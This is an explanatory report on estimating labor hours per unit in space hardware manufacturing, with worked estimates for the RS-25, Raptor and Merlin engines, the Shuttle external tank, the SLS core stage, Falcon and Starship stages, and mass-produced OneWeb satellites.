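# How much labor goes into building rockets and satellites, and how far automation could raise output

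## What is labor content, and how can it be measured from outside a factory?

The labor content of a product is the number of working hours it takes to make one unit. Companies that build rocket engines, launch vehicles and satellites rarely publish this number, so outsiders estimate it from what they do announce, mainly how many people they employ and how many units they deliver. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide whose hours to count and to find headcount and output figures that cover the same work.

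### What the factories build, and in what order

A liquid-fuel rocket engine is built from pumps, valves, manifolds (branching pipes) and combustion chambers. A well-documented example is the RS-25. Four of these engines power the main stage of NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for the Artemis Moon flights. *L3Harris testing brand new RS-25 engines for future Artemis launches* (Sloss, 2025) describes how L3Harris builds them. Workers in Los Angeles make the components, including the nozzle and the manifold that forms the engine's structural core. Technicians at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi then gather a full set of parts into a kit, assemble the engine and move it to a test stand for its acceptance test, which each finished unit must pass before delivery. In this test the engine fires for 500 seconds, according to NASA, about as long as it burns in flight. After some mechanical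 and electrical checks, the engine goes into storage.

A rocket stage is mostly tank. According to NASA's *Space Launch System Core Stage*, the SLS core stage starts as ten barrel sections, four domes and seven rings. Workers join these, mostly by welding, into five large pieces: two propellant tanks, an engine section and two connecting structures. NASA's *Piece by Piece* describes the next steps. Test crews fill the oxygen tank with water and pressurize the hydrogen tank with gas to check that the welds hold. Workers clean and prime every piece, install plumbing, insulation and 45 miles of wiring, stack the pieces into two halves, and join the halves. The whole stage then goes to a stand for a test firing. Joan Funk, who led the core stage work at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, compared the finished welds to the foundation, walls and roof of a house. Much of the work after welding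 is fitting cable, pipe and electronics into tight spaces.

A satellite has fewer heavy parts and more electronics than a rocket. Airbus OneWeb Satellites, a joint venture, mass-produces internet satellites in Florida. Its floor plan, which Timmermann showed in a 2022 talk, has separate areas for propulsion, solar arrays, avionics (the onboard electronics) and payload, plus a final assembly line. According to *Integration and Test* (Sebestyen, Fujikawa and colleagues, 2018), engineers usually test the components, assemble them, check that the whole spacecraft functions, and then test it under heat, vibration and vacuum before shipping it to the launch site. One-off spacecraft need more work. *Building and testing spacecraft*, a European Space Agency (ESA) guide, describes at least two earlier versions that engineers build only for testing, so a good part of the labor behind a single scientific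 probe can go into test hardware.

### Whose hours count

Touch labor is the hours people spend working directly on the hardware, such as welding, assembling, wiring and testing it. Support labor is the hours of the engineers, planners, inspectors, buyers and managers who keep production going without building anything themselves. Whole-chain labor is all the hours that go into a unit, including hours worked at suppliers of parts and materials.

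The choice of whose hours to count can matter more than any measurement error. For example, a hypothetical satellite might need 800 hours from technicians, 1,200 from the staff around them and 4,000 from workers at suppliers.

| Boundary | Hours included | Labor content |
|---|---|---|
| Touch labor only | 800 | 800 hours |
| Touch and support labor | 800 + 1,200 | 2,000 hours |
| Whole-chain labor | 800 + 1,200 + 4,000 | 6,000 hours |

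All three totals are correct, but the largest is seven and a half times the smallest, so a labor figure is nearly useless unless readers know which work it includes.

Companies' own accounts don't provide a consistent measure of labor content. Accountants divide labor into direct hours, roughly those a firm charges to a particular contract, and indirect hours, which go into overhead. *Analyzing Direct Labor Costs*, a training chapter from the US Defense Acquisition University, warns that firms classify labor differently. One plant may count an inspector's hours as direct labor, while another counts them as overhead.

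A company's labor per unit also depends on how much of the work it leaves to suppliers. *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008) reports a study of US military aircraft by the research institute RAND, which found that labor cost per aircraft fell as manufacturers outsourced more work. Over the same period, bought material and equipment rose from 45% of an aircraft's cost in 1970 to 62%. Some of that rise came from more expensive metals, especially titanium, but some of the labor had moved to other companies' payrolls. Vertical integration, which means making parts in-house instead of buying them, raises a company's own hours per unit even if total hours across the supply chain stay the same.

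Even for touch labor alone, "hours" can mean standard hours or actual hours. Industrial engineers set a labor standard, the time a task should take, by observing workers or by adding up known times for basic motions. *Chapter Introduction*, the same university's chapter on work measurement, gives the example of a task that takes an average worker 170 minutes of actual effort. Allowing 15% of the working time for breaks, fatigue and unavoidable delays brings the standard to 200 minutes. Real work usually takes longer than the standard, and the chapter measures the overrun with the realization factor, which is actual hours divided by standard hours. In its second example, workers repeat a 1.5-hour task 100 times and take 300 hours instead of 150, a factor of 2. At that factor, the first task would take 400 minutes. A company that quotes standard hours may therefore be reporting only half the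 hours it pays for.

### The estimating formula

From outside, nobody can time the tasks. What an outsider can do is divide all the hours that a plant's staff work by the number of units they finish:

hours per unit = workers × weekly hours ÷ weekly output

Suppose a plant employs 500 people, each working 40 hours a week, and delivers 10 units a week. Its staff work 20,000 hours a week, so each unit takes 2,000 hours. If 200 of the employees are technicians and 300 are support staff, the 2,000 hours include touch and support labor but not suppliers' labor, as in the middle row of the table above.

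The formula counts all paid time, including time spent waiting for parts and redoing bad work. This is an advantage when estimating how many people it takes to produce a given number of rockets, but it means the result shouldn't be compared with a figure in standard hours.

An error in any input changes the estimate by the same factor. If the plant really delivers five units a week, each one takes 4,000 hours instead of 2,000. If output is as stated but employees work 50-hour weeks, each unit takes 2,500. The output figure is usually the bigger concern, because companies are more likely to double a production target than to misstate their workforce by half.

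Labor content also depends on when it is measured, because hours per unit fall as a plant's accumulated output grows. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) trace this pattern to Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. Workers learn the job, while engineers correct design and tooling mistakes, resolve parts shortages and find better methods.

### Throughput, cycle time and takt time

Companies talk about speed far more readily than about labor, and three measures of speed are easy to confuse. Throughput is the number of units finished per week or year. Cycle time is how long one unit spends in the factory, from the first operation to delivery. Takt time is the interval between finished units that a line must keep to meet its target rate. Managing Research Library's *takt time* gives the standard calculation, which divides available working time by the number of units customers want. For example, a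 plant that runs 480 minutes a day and has to supply 240 widgets a day must finish one every two minutes. The invented plant, with 40 working hours and 10 units a week, must finish one every four hours.

Sources differ mostly in how they use the term "cycle time". The definition here is close to the one in the US government's *Manufacturing Cycle Time*, which covers the time from an order's arrival on the plant floor to the end of testing. But the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Cycle Time* also applies the term to a single part or process. In that sense, a satellite line could have a cycle time of four hours at each station even if every satellite spends weeks in the building.

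Throughput and cycle time are tied together by Little's law:

units in progress = throughput × cycle time

If the invented plant finishes 10 units a week and each spends six weeks inside, there are 60 units on the floor. The 10 units finished each week have used a total of 60 unit-weeks of floor time. Each unit on the floor adds one unit-week per week, so there must be 60 of them. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) applies the same rule to a chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in process on average, so each wafer spends an average of 45 days inside.

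The law is useful because any two of the quantities give the third. Sloss reported at least a dozen RS-25 nozzles in production in Los Angeles in the summer of 2025, and L3Harris was working toward four a year. Twelve nozzles at four a year implies about three years for each. This estimate is rough because L3Harris had not yet reached that rate for nozzles and was still increasing production. Little and Graves show that the law requires the amount of unfinished work to be about the same at the start and end of the period, and the average age of that work to stay steady. A factory that is still increasing production does not meet either condition very well.

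Ramp-ups also distort the labor formula. Suppose that over ten weeks the invented plant delivers 100 units while the number of unfinished units on its floor grows from 60 to 80. If unfinished units are half-built on average, the extra 20 represent the work of 10 complete units, so the staff have done the work of 110. Dividing their 200,000 hours by 100 deliveries gives 2,000 hours per unit, but the true figure is about 1,820. The overstatement can be far larger for a plant that has delivered only a handful of units and has dozens under way.

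Labor content can't be calculated from any of these speeds without a headcount. At the invented plant, 500 people work on 60 units, or a little over eight people per unit. If managers halved the cycle time to three weeks by cutting the waiting between stations, there would be 30 units on the floor and nearly 17 people per unit, but each unit would still take 2,000 hours of labor. Because cycle time can change without changing throughput, it is also a mistake to compare one plant's throughput with another's cycle time. In its press release for the opening of the Florida plant, OneWeb Satellites (2019) compared "up to two satellites every day" with the more than a year that traditional manufacturers need for one satellite. A plant that takes a year to build each satellite can also deliver two a day if it has room for a year's worth of them.

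The bottleneck is the step or input that limits the throughput of the whole system, so adding more of anything else doesn't raise output. An RS-25 engine needs one of each major part. Mike Lauer, who runs the program at L3Harris, told Sloss that it was already easily producing four main combustion chambers a year, while nozzles and turbopumps lagged. Nozzle delivery was determining the schedule for the third new engine. Adding staff to combustion chambers would have raised the labor hours per engine without producing more engines. A bottleneck may be a shortage of workers, but it may also be a machine, a test stand or a supplier.

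### Errors that recur with public figures

The most common mistake is to divide by a nameplate rate, the rate a company designed or announced its factory to reach, instead of the rate it has sustained. An interview in Aerospace America described the Florida satellite plant, while it was still being set up, as "sized, basically, to do two satellites a day." On a five-day week that is about 500 a year, or 1,500 in three years. Timmermann's slides, three years after the opening, repeated the figure of two a day but listed only 502 satellites in orbit. Some finished satellites may have been waiting for a launch, but the whole production run was only 648. An estimate based on the nameplate rate would therefore understate hours per satellite by a factor of 2.3 to 3. The plant may still have been capable of two a day, since building 648 satellites didn't require keeping up that pace for three years.

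Headcounts bring the opposite error, because they tend to include people who aren't making the product. If 100 of the invented plant's 500 workers are designing the next model, the current one takes 1,600 hours, not 2,000. In 2025, L3Harris's RS-25 staff were building new engines, but they were also looking after engines left over from the Space Shuttle, helping to replace one on the Artemis II rocket, and planning a test engine for future upgrades. Dividing all their hours by the number of new engines would count a lot of other work as labor on the new engines.

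Supplier work is the easiest labor to leave out of an estimate because it doesn't appear in the company's headcount. The Florida plant had 300 employees by Timmermann's count, but its 40 direct suppliers had sent it 210,000 items, around 400 for every satellite then in orbit. According to NASA, Boeing worked with 442 other businesses to build the SLS core stage as its prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract and is responsible for the finished system. Even the RS-25 nozzle, which L3Harris makes itself, goes to a machine shop in Indianapolis and back partway through production. Leaving suppliers out is legitimate if the omission is stated, but the resulting estimate can mislead when it is used to compare a company that buys most of its parts with one that makes them.

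Comparing labor per unit can also mislead when the products differ. Airbus (2023) said its joint venture with OneWeb had gone from a manufacturing cycle of years to two satellites a day, while cutting the mass from several tonnes. The OneWeb satellite weighs 150 kg. Suppose a traditional three-tonne satellite took 60,000 labor hours and a 150 kg one took 3,000. The small satellite would need one-twentieth of the labor per unit, but both would take 20 hours per kilogram, so the whole gain would come from building something smaller.

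Hours per kilogram is a fairer basis, though a crude one. In a survey of aircraft manufacturers, RAND's *New Processes for the Estimation of Military Airframe Costs* collected labor hours per pound separately for seven materials and six kinds of labor, because the hours depend on what the structure is made of. They also depend on complexity. Younossi, Kennedy and Graser (2001), in *Military Airframe Costs*, concluded that the more complex airframes of future fighters might cancel out the savings from new manufacturing methods. A kilogram of welded aluminum tank takes a very different amount of work from a kilogram of satellite electronics, so the measure is most useful for comparing products of the same kind, such as two tanks or two communications satellites.

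## How much labor does a rocket engine take?

Neither NASA nor the companies that build large rocket engines appear to have published how many hours of labor one takes. Headcounts and contract prices suggest that each RS-25 takes between 125,000 and 660,000 hours. Raptor, the SpaceX engine that powers the Starship rocket, produces about the same thrust and probably takes between 3,000 and 16,000 hours. Both ranges are rough, and the one for Raptor depends on guesses about staffing, but the low estimate for the RS-25 is still nearly eight times the high estimate for Raptor.

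### Where the hours go

A powerful engine burns its propellant at high pressure, and the propellant has to enter at an even higher pressure or the burning gas would flow back up the pipes. Tanks strong enough to supply that pressure would be too heavy, so virtually every engine that puts a rocket into orbit uses pumps, as Potter (2026) explains in *How SpaceX Streamlined the Raptor Engine*. In engines like the RS-25 and Raptor, turbines drive these pumps, which are called turbopumps. Turbopumps have very cold liquid, very hot gas and fast-spinning rotors packed close together, and much of the labor goes into making parts that survive these conditions.

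The nozzle is the RS-25's most labor-intensive component and the hardest to make, according to L3Harris' *Aerojet Rocketdyne Completes RS-25 Certification Testing for Artemis V and Beyond*. Its tubes carry liquid hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit, a fraction of an inch from exhaust at roughly 6,000 degrees. According to Sloss in *Aerojet Rocketdyne progressing towards six-engine RS-25 production run*, workers weld four pieces into a jacket, line it with more than a thousand cooling tubes, and add a ring-shaped manifold at the bottom to distribute hydrogen to the tubes. Fitting the thin tubes together is slow, and damaged tubes have to be scrapped.

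Much of the work on a combustion chamber used to be welding. For each weld, someone also has to clean and align the parts beforehand, inspect the joint afterward, and sometimes grind it out and start again. The new RS-25 chamber has 71% fewer welds than the old one, according to Aerojet Rocketdyne (2023), the L3Harris subsidiary that makes the engine. Workers now bond many of the joints with heat and high pressure instead of welding them.

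The powerhead combines the hot-gas manifold, the main injector and two smaller burners that drive the turbines. The high-pressure turbopumps attach to it. Lauer told Sloss that the turbopumps and nozzles took the most time. The turbopumps' rotors turn so fast that a slight imbalance can wreck them, so workers must measure and fit each one very precisely. Aerojet Rocketdyne assembles the high-pressure pumps in Florida and the low-pressure ones at Stennis.

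Other companies supply some of the remaining hardware. For the Space Shuttle version of the engine, HR Textron made the valve actuators and Honeywell made the controller. NASA (2015) counted more than 35 subcontractors in about 12 states over the life of that program.

The last steps are final assembly and the acceptance test. The planned rate is only one firing per quarter, and most of the labor at this stage goes into fitting the engine to the stand, connecting instruments, studying the data, and inspecting everything again afterward.

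### The RS-25

NASA hired Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2015 to restart RS-25 production and build six engines. In May 2020 it ordered 18 more for $1.79 billion, or just under $100 million each. Counting both contracts, SpaceNews put the total at nearly $3.5 billion for 24 engines, about $145 million each. The first contract called for two engines a year and the second for four. Production hasn't reached four a year yet. L3Harris tested the first new engine in June 2025, and Lauer expected to finish three more in 2026.

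The best clue to the labor involved is how Aerojet Rocketdyne prepared to go from two engines a year to four. It added about 60 fitters, welders, machinists, quality engineers and inspectors in Los Angeles and spent $59 million on new equipment and 30,000 square feet of extra factory space, the San Fernando Valley Business Journal reported. If each of the 60 works 2,000 hours a year, they supply 120,000 hours for two extra engines, or 60,000 hours per engine.

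That is surely too low for a whole engine, because it leaves out any work that existing staff took on, all design engineering, the turbopump plant in Florida, and Stennis. Area Development's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Expands Rocket Engine Assembly Plant In Stennis, Mississippi* gave a headcount of 130 at Stennis in 2016, which was expected to pass 200. At four engines a year, 130 to 200 people would add 65,000 to 100,000 hours per engine. Some of them were there to work on a different engine, the AR1, but Lauer said in 2025 that the Stennis workforce was still growing to support the RS-25. Adding the two sites gives 125,000 to 160,000 hours per engine, and the lower figure is the bottom of the range.

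The contract price of $100 million per engine sets a rough ceiling on labor. If an hour of labor costs $150, including overhead and profit, that price would buy at most about 660,000 hours, including suppliers' hours. At four engines a year, that is around 1,300 people working full time. At $100 an hour, the ceiling would be a million hours. Some of the money pays for metal and machines, so the real figure is lower. The $145 million price includes the one-time cost of reopening the production line, so this estimate doesn't use it.

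Older records don't narrow the range. Rocketdyne's Canoga Park site, which developed the F-1 engine for the Apollo program's Saturn V rocket, employed around 20,000 people at its peak, according to the San Fernando Valley Business Journal. At 40 hours a week, they would have worked about 40 million hours a year. If they had delivered 100 engines a year, each would have taken 400,000 hours, or more, since weeks of 60 or 70 hours were not unusual. But Rocketdyne was designing and testing several engines at once, so this figure is a poor guide to the hours needed to build one more F-1.

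### Merlin and Raptor

There are some good figures for SpaceX's engine output, but no public headcount for its engine lines. The closest figure is 500 workers at McGregor, Texas, in 2021, from Davenport's *New Raptor Factory under construction at SpaceX McGregor amid continued engine testing*. But SpaceX built its engines in Hawthorne, California, at the time. McGregor was a test site, and its staff tested Merlin engines and every Falcon rocket stage as well as Raptors.

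In 2021, Elon Musk said SpaceX was finishing almost one Raptor every 48 hours, which Teslarati converted to about 180 a year. On October 31, 2022, NASA's Mark Kirasich told an advisory committee that the company had reached its goal of seven a week about three months earlier, according to Young's *SpaceX is building one next-gen Raptor engine every day*. The running total suggests that this rate was new. SpaceX had started on engines numbered in the 150s in 2021, and the total was nearly 400 when Wccftech published *SpaceX Has Built Nearly 400 Starship Raptor Rocket Engines*, after Kirasich spoke. SpaceX therefore built roughly 250 engines in at least ten months, an average of fewer than six a week.

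SpaceX doesn't seem to have announced a production rate for 2026, but we can estimate the minimum number of engines it built from its flights. Raptor 3, the current version, first flew in May 2026 on Flight 12, the first mission of the new Starship model (The Next Web, *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*). Flight 14 followed on September 28 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year*). By late October, SpaceX had also test-fired both stages for Flight 15 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX fires up Starship upper stage ahead of landmark Flight 15*). Each Starship has 33 engines on its booster and six on its upper stage, so the four vehicles for Flights 12 through 15 need 156 engines if SpaceX reused none.

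Raptor 3 was still approaching its final qualification tests in September 2025 (NASASpaceflight, 2025). If SpaceX built all 156 engines after that, it averaged at least 140 a year, or nearly three a week. Actual output was probably higher, by an unknown amount, because this count leaves out spares, rejects and engines used only for testing.

Merlin output also has to be estimated from launch records. A Falcon 9 has nine Merlins on its booster, which SpaceX usually recovers, and one on its expendable upper stage. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, reports 170 missions in 2025, with 159 launches on boosters that had flown before. Five of the missions were Starship tests. The other 165 used one upper-stage engine each and six to eight new Falcon boosters between them, depending on whether the 159 includes Starship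 boosters. The year's flights therefore needed about 220 to 240 new Merlins.

The table below shows how many hours of labor each engine would take for every 1,000 workers, assuming a 2,000-hour work year.

| Engine | Engines per year | Hours per engine for each 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| RS-25, first contract | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| RS-25, target rate | 4 | 500,000 |
| Merlin, 2025 | about 230, from launches | 8,700 |
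| Raptor, 2021 | about 180 | 11,000 |
| Raptor, autumn 2022 | about 365 | 5,500 |
| Raptor 3, 2025–26 | at least 140, from launches | at most 14,000 |

A Raptor engine would have taken about 2,700 hours of labor in autumn 2022 with a staff of 500, or about 16,400 with a staff of 3,000. These headcounts are guesses, chosen to be clearly low and clearly high for a factory that finishes an engine every day. They include support staff but not suppliers' workers.

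Two other public numbers would give badly wrong estimates of labor per engine. Dividing by the McGregor factory's nameplate rate, which Teslarati put at 800 to 1,000 engines a year, would cut the 2022 estimate by more than half. Counting test firings would overstate output, because SpaceX can fire one engine many times. *Raptor 3 testing ramps up at SpaceX McGregor* (Alcantarilla Romera, 2025) reported 24 Raptor firings in one week of August 2025.

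### Simpler designs and higher volume

An RS-25 may take dozens of times as many labor hours to build as a Raptor, partly because SpaceX has simplified the Raptor and partly because it makes far more engines.

The RS-25 gives some idea of what simplification alone can do, because Aerojet Rocketdyne changed many parts before building any of the new engines. The nozzle jacket went from 37 pieces to four, and a liquid oxygen manifold from 13 to one. Another manifold that used to move through six machining areas now stays on one machine. Replacing complicated flexible joints in the propellant ducts with hoses helped make the ducts 62% cheaper. That change was possible partly because SLS doesn't need to swivel its engines as far as the Shuttle did, so some of the saving came from an easier requirement.

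Removing parts doesn't always save labor in proportion. Aerojet Rocketdyne took 1,200 parts out of the powerhead, but the first unit's fabrication time fell by only 15%. L3Harris credits the new bonding method with halving the combustion chamber's cost and fabrication time, and Aerojet Rocketdyne says the chamber now takes 22 months less to make. If both figures use the same baseline, the old chamber took almost four years. The time savings are in cycle time rather than labor hours, and some of the months saved may have been waiting time.

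The target for the whole engine is a 30% cut in cost, phased in over the production contract. Jim Maser of Aerojet Rocketdyne told SpaceNews that a redesigned nozzle and a 3D-printed powerhead could raise the total saving to 50% and shorten production from four years to three. He also said the company was not changing the fundamental design. So even on an optimistic estimate, simplifying an existing engine saves about half, at least in cost.

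Labor per engine falls as volume rises, because workers get faster with practice. Aerojet Rocketdyne cut the touch labor for stacking nozzle tubes by 50% between the first nozzle and the fourth, and scrapped 90% fewer tubes on the fourth than on the previous three. Going from one unit to four is two doublings of output, so each doubling cut the hours by about 29%, compared with 20% on the classic learning curve for aircraft. If the trend continued, the 24th nozzle would need a fifth of the tube-stacking hours of the first, but that seems optimistic. Production had just resumed after a 15-year gap, so there were probably many easy mistakes to fix, and the team was introducing new tools at the same time.

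Higher volume also spreads support labor over more engines. If the RS-25 program had 1,000 people when it was set up for two engines a year, each engine would take a million hours of labor. Adding 60 people and doubling output would bring that down to 530,000, with no change to the engine and no one working faster. A program that builds only a few engines still needs people to manage suppliers, maintain test equipment and keep the records that NASA requires, and most of that work doesn't double when output does.

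At SpaceX, the two effects are harder to separate because the design and the volume changed together. Kirasich said that Raptor 2 had fewer parts than Raptor 1 and took less time to build and test. SpaceX was also making Raptor 2 when the rate reached seven engines a week, and by then it had planned a new factory for the engine. On the aircraft curve, going from 150 engines to 400 would reduce hours per engine by about 27%. The rest of the increase in output must have come from the simpler design or from more workers and machines, and there is no way to tell which without headcounts.

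SpaceX went further with Raptor 3, moving external plumbing and wiring inside the engine and removing the heat shield, according to Aviation Week's *The Algorithm*. The engine looked so bare that Tory Bruno, then head of the rival United Launch Alliance, accused SpaceX of showing one that was only partly assembled. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, replied with a picture of it firing. Raptor 3 produces about 35% more thrust than Raptor 1, so labor per unit of thrust would have fallen even if the hours per engine had stayed the same.

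Raptor 3 probably takes less labor than Raptor 2, since it has fewer pipes to route and fewer joints to inspect. But passages inside a metal part are harder to make and check than a pipe on the outside, so some of the work may have moved from assembly to machining and inspection. TCT Magazine's *SpaceX simplifies Raptor engine* raises the possibility that SpaceX prints some of these parts. Potter found no official schematics and no teardown of a Raptor, so outsiders can't count its parts or the hours of labor that go into it.

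A rough calculation suggests that practice alone doesn't account for the gap. The middles of the two ranges are about 290,000 hours for the RS-25 and 7,000 for Raptor, a ratio of about 40. By late 2022, SpaceX had built about 100 times as many Raptors as Aerojet Rocketdyne had built new nozzles when it reported its savings. On the aircraft curve, 100 times the output would cut labor per unit by a factor of about 4.4. That leaves a factor of about nine for everything else, including the simpler engine, support staff spread over more engines, and looser customer requirements. The ranges are so uncertain that this factor could easily be two or 50.

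### Why price is a poor stand-in for hours

By the estimates here, an RS-25 takes at most about 240 times as much labor as a Raptor. Comparing prices would be easier, but it gives a larger gap. NASA pays about $100 million for an RS-25, and Musk's long-term target for Raptor was less than $250,000 per engine, a ratio of about 400. Using the $145 million figure for the RS-25, the ratio is about 580.

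One reason is that the two numbers measure different things. The RS-25 figure is the price a customer pays, which includes special test equipment, overhead for the technical and financial information that NASA requires, and work to ensure the mission succeeds. "There's a fair amount of labor above and beyond just making parts," said Maser, who declined to give the cost of the engine alone. The Raptor figure is SpaceX's target for its internal cost. At $150 an hour, $250,000 buys fewer than 1,700 hours of labor, even if the materials are free. At one engine a day, that would pay for about 300 people, including those at suppliers. The target makes more sense for a factory building 1,000 engines a year, where it would pay for about 830 people.

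Prices also change for reasons unrelated to labor. Critics of the 2020 contract compared it with a widely quoted price of $40 million for a Shuttle engine, but nobody seems to know what year that figure comes from. SpaceNews calculated that it would be about $64 million in 2020 dollars if it dates from 2000, which would make the new engine much more expensive than the old one. If it dates from 1980, it would be nearly $150 million, and the new engine would be about a third cheaper. We can't tell from either comparison whether the new engine takes more hours to build.

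## How much labor does a launch vehicle take?

A rocket that flies only once can take hundreds of thousands of hours of labor, even without its engines. The Space Shuttle's external tank, which held propellant and had no engines, took between 430,000 and 910,000 hours. A flight of SpaceX's Falcon 9 probably takes a few tens of thousands of hours, mainly because SpaceX builds upper stages in large numbers and reuses its boosters. The tank estimate comes from a headcount and a contract price. The Falcon estimate depends on guesses about staffing, but a rough upper limit puts the Falcon's labor below the tank's.

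### Where the hours go on a stage

The Shuttle's external tank is a good example of what tank-making alone involves. According to NASA's *Space Transportation System* (2015), a history of the Shuttle's hardware, the tank was about 154 feet long and carried 1.6 million pounds of propellant. Its designers kept moving parts to a minimum because every flight needed a new one.

Large, thin pieces of metal have to fit together closely before anyone can weld them. One section of the oxygen tank consisted of twelve curved panels, and NASA's history describes workers trimming the edges to fit. After welding, they loaded each tank to at least 113% of its design limit to expose any critical flaws. A chemical film protected the bare aluminum from corrosion and helped the primer stick. Machines sprayed foam insulation over most of the surface, and people did the awkward areas by hand. When Lockheed Martin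 switched to a lighter aluminum-lithium alloy, its engineers had to refine the methods for welding and for repairing bad welds.

Repairs can take a lot of time. When auditors from NASA's Office of Inspector General visited the SLS core stage plant in April 2023, they saw an oxygen tank dome that workers had set aside because its welds did not meet specifications (NASA OIG, 2024). Boeing and NASA still had to decide whether the dome was safe to use.

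A complete stage also needs wiring, plumbing and engines. Technicians have to connect each engine to propellant lines and wiring, check for leaks and test the controls, and a Starship booster has 33 engines. A simpler engine can therefore also save work on the stage. SpaceX says the simpler Raptor 3 saves nearly a ton of vehicle mass per engine. Unlike most stages, Starship's upper stage needs heat-shield tiles for its return through the atmosphere. SpaceX makes the tiles at a Florida facility called the Bakery, and workers attach thousands of them to each ship.

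### The Shuttle external tank

Lockheed Martin built the external tank at the Michoud Assembly Facility, a NASA-owned plant in New Orleans where Boeing now builds the SLS core stage. About 2,000 people worked there when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, according to *ET*, a Space.com article about the plant. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, they worked four million hours a year in total.

The number of tanks to divide by is less certain. In October 2000, NASA ordered 35 tanks at a rate of eight a year, SpaceNews reported. NASA later extended the contract to September 2008 and lowered the rate to at least six a year. The 35 tanks average only 4.4 a year over the full eight years.

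| Tanks per year | Where the rate comes from | Hours per tank |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Original contract | 500,000 |
| 6 | Minimum in the revised contract | 670,000 |
| 4.4 | 35 tanks over eight years | 910,000 |

The contract price suggests a lower figure. The original $1.15 billion plus the $341 million for the extension comes to about $43 million per tank. I assume an hour of labor cost $100 with overhead, less than the $150 used for recent engine contracts because wages have risen since. At that rate, $43 million would buy at most about 430,000 hours. If each tank took 910,000 hours, the price would come to $47 an hour, which is implausibly little to cover labor, metal, foam and the upkeep of the plant. Some of the 2,000 people were probably doing other work in 2005, such as redesigning the tank after foam from one of them fatally damaged the orbiter Columbia in 2003.

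A fair range is 430,000 to 910,000 hours, and the true figure is more likely in the lower half. The range includes support labor at Michoud but few of the hours worked at the program's roughly 2,000 subcontractors and suppliers. Those companies machined panels for the hydrogen tank and shaped many of the curved pieces, so total labor across the supply chain was higher.

A lightweight tank took about two years to build, and the changes after Columbia increased that to more than three. By Little's law, a plant finishing six tanks a year would have had about 12 in progress before the changes and more than 18 after. NASA's history doesn't separate the extra time into work and waiting, so we can't tell from it how much labor the changes added.

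The tank was also an early example of a production target missed by a wide margin. The early plan was for 445 Shuttle flights at 60 a year, and engineers designed the tank and its manufacturing processes for that rate (NASA 2015). Lockheed Martin and its predecessor built 136 tanks in the 37 years after the first contract (Eddy 2010, *NASA Future Uncertain as Lockheed Ends Shuttle Tank Production*). That is an average of 3.7 a year, one-sixteenth of the planned flight rate. Designing the tank for mass production did not make its labor cheap when so few were ordered.

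### The SLS core stage, ULA and Ariane 6

There is no good public headcount for the SLS core stage, but the external tank gives a rough starting point. The last version of the tank weighed about 26.5 tonnes empty, so it took 16,000 to 34,000 hours of labor per tonne. The core stage weighs about 85 tonnes empty, or 71 without its four engines. At the same rate, the stage without engines would take 1.1 to 2.4 million hours.

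The real figure is probably higher, because a core stage has far more wiring and plumbing than an external tank and Boeing builds it much more slowly. NASA hired Boeing in 2012 to build two core stages, according to NASA OIG. The first left Michoud in January 2020 and the second in July 2024. Over those four and a half years, every 1,000 people at the plant would have worked nine million hours. Some of that time went into later stages, but keeping a staff that size would still add a lot to the cost of each stage delivered.

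The cost of an SLS rocket also gives a very loose ceiling on the labor it takes. The inspector general estimated that one rocket of the planned Block 1B version would cost at least $2.5 billion to produce, according to Ex Terra's *OIG Recommends Transition of SLS Production to Commercial Service Contract*. Subtracting $400 million for four engines leaves $2.1 billion. At $150 an hour, that would buy 14 million hours, including suppliers' work, for the core stage, the upper stage, the solid boosters and everything else.

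United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, has roughly 2,700 employees and launched six rockets in 2025, which works out to about 900,000 labor hours per launch. This figure includes launch crews and designers as well as factory workers, but excludes the labor to build the main engines, which ULA buys. It also assumes that ULA builds about as many rockets in a year as it launches, which is doubtful because ULA is using up its last Atlas rockets while building a stock of their replacement, Vulcan.

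Ariane 6, Europe's main heavy rocket, flew four times in 2025, so every 1,000 workers, at 2,000 hours a year each, would add 500,000 hours per flight. Its manufacturer, ArianeGroup, has thousands of employees in France and Germany, but many of them build missiles, so dividing the whole company's hours by four would give a poor estimate of the labor per rocket.

### Falcon

Each of SpaceX's 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025 used a new second stage, but 157 reused a booster, so the company needed only eight new boosters. SpaceX builds both stages in Hawthorne, California, and had to finish a second stage about every 53 hours to keep up with the flights. The pace was similar in the first half of 2026, for which SpaceX (2026) reported 78 launches, including Starship.

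SpaceX doesn't publish a headcount for Hawthorne, and the plant also makes engines, Dragon spacecraft, Starlink user terminals and parts for Starship. But the company's total headcount puts a ceiling on its own labor per launch. If all of its 22,000 or so employees worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing but support Falcon, each launch would take 267,000 hours. At 60 hours a week, the figure would be about 400,000. Both figures are below the low estimate for one external tank. They leave out suppliers, but most of the employees they include have nothing to do with Falcon, such as those who build satellites or run data centers.

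The second stage alone would take about 12,000 hours of labor per unit for every 1,000 workers employed on it. Low and high guesses of 500 and 2,500 workers give a range of 6,000 to 30,000 hours, excluding the engine.

### Starship so far

Starship is harder to estimate because SpaceX is still changing it. The company builds and tests the vehicle at Starbase, on the Texas coast, where its main factory is Starfactory. Two of the five Starship flights in 2025 reused a booster, so the five flights took five new upper stages and three new boosters. SpaceX also built stages that year that didn't fly, so eight is a minimum for the number it built.

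If 2,000 to 4,000 people at Starbase worked on those eight stages, each stage took 500,000 to 1 million hours. The headcounts are guesses, and the hours include designing new versions, building test equipment and preparing launches. As a ceiling, the $3.0 billion SpaceX spent on Starship research and development in 2025 would buy 20 million hours at $150 an hour, or 2.5 million per stage. The Starbase hours don't include engines. At 3,000 to 16,000 hours per Raptor, the 33 on a booster would add roughly 100,000 to 530,000 hours.

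| Stage, without engine labor | Empty mass, tonnes | Hours per unit | Hours per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| External tank | 26.5 | 430,000–910,000 | 16,000–34,000 |
| Falcon second stage | about 4 | 6,000–30,000 | 1,500–7,600 |
| Starship stage, 2025 | about 190 | 500,000–1,000,000 | 2,600–5,300 |

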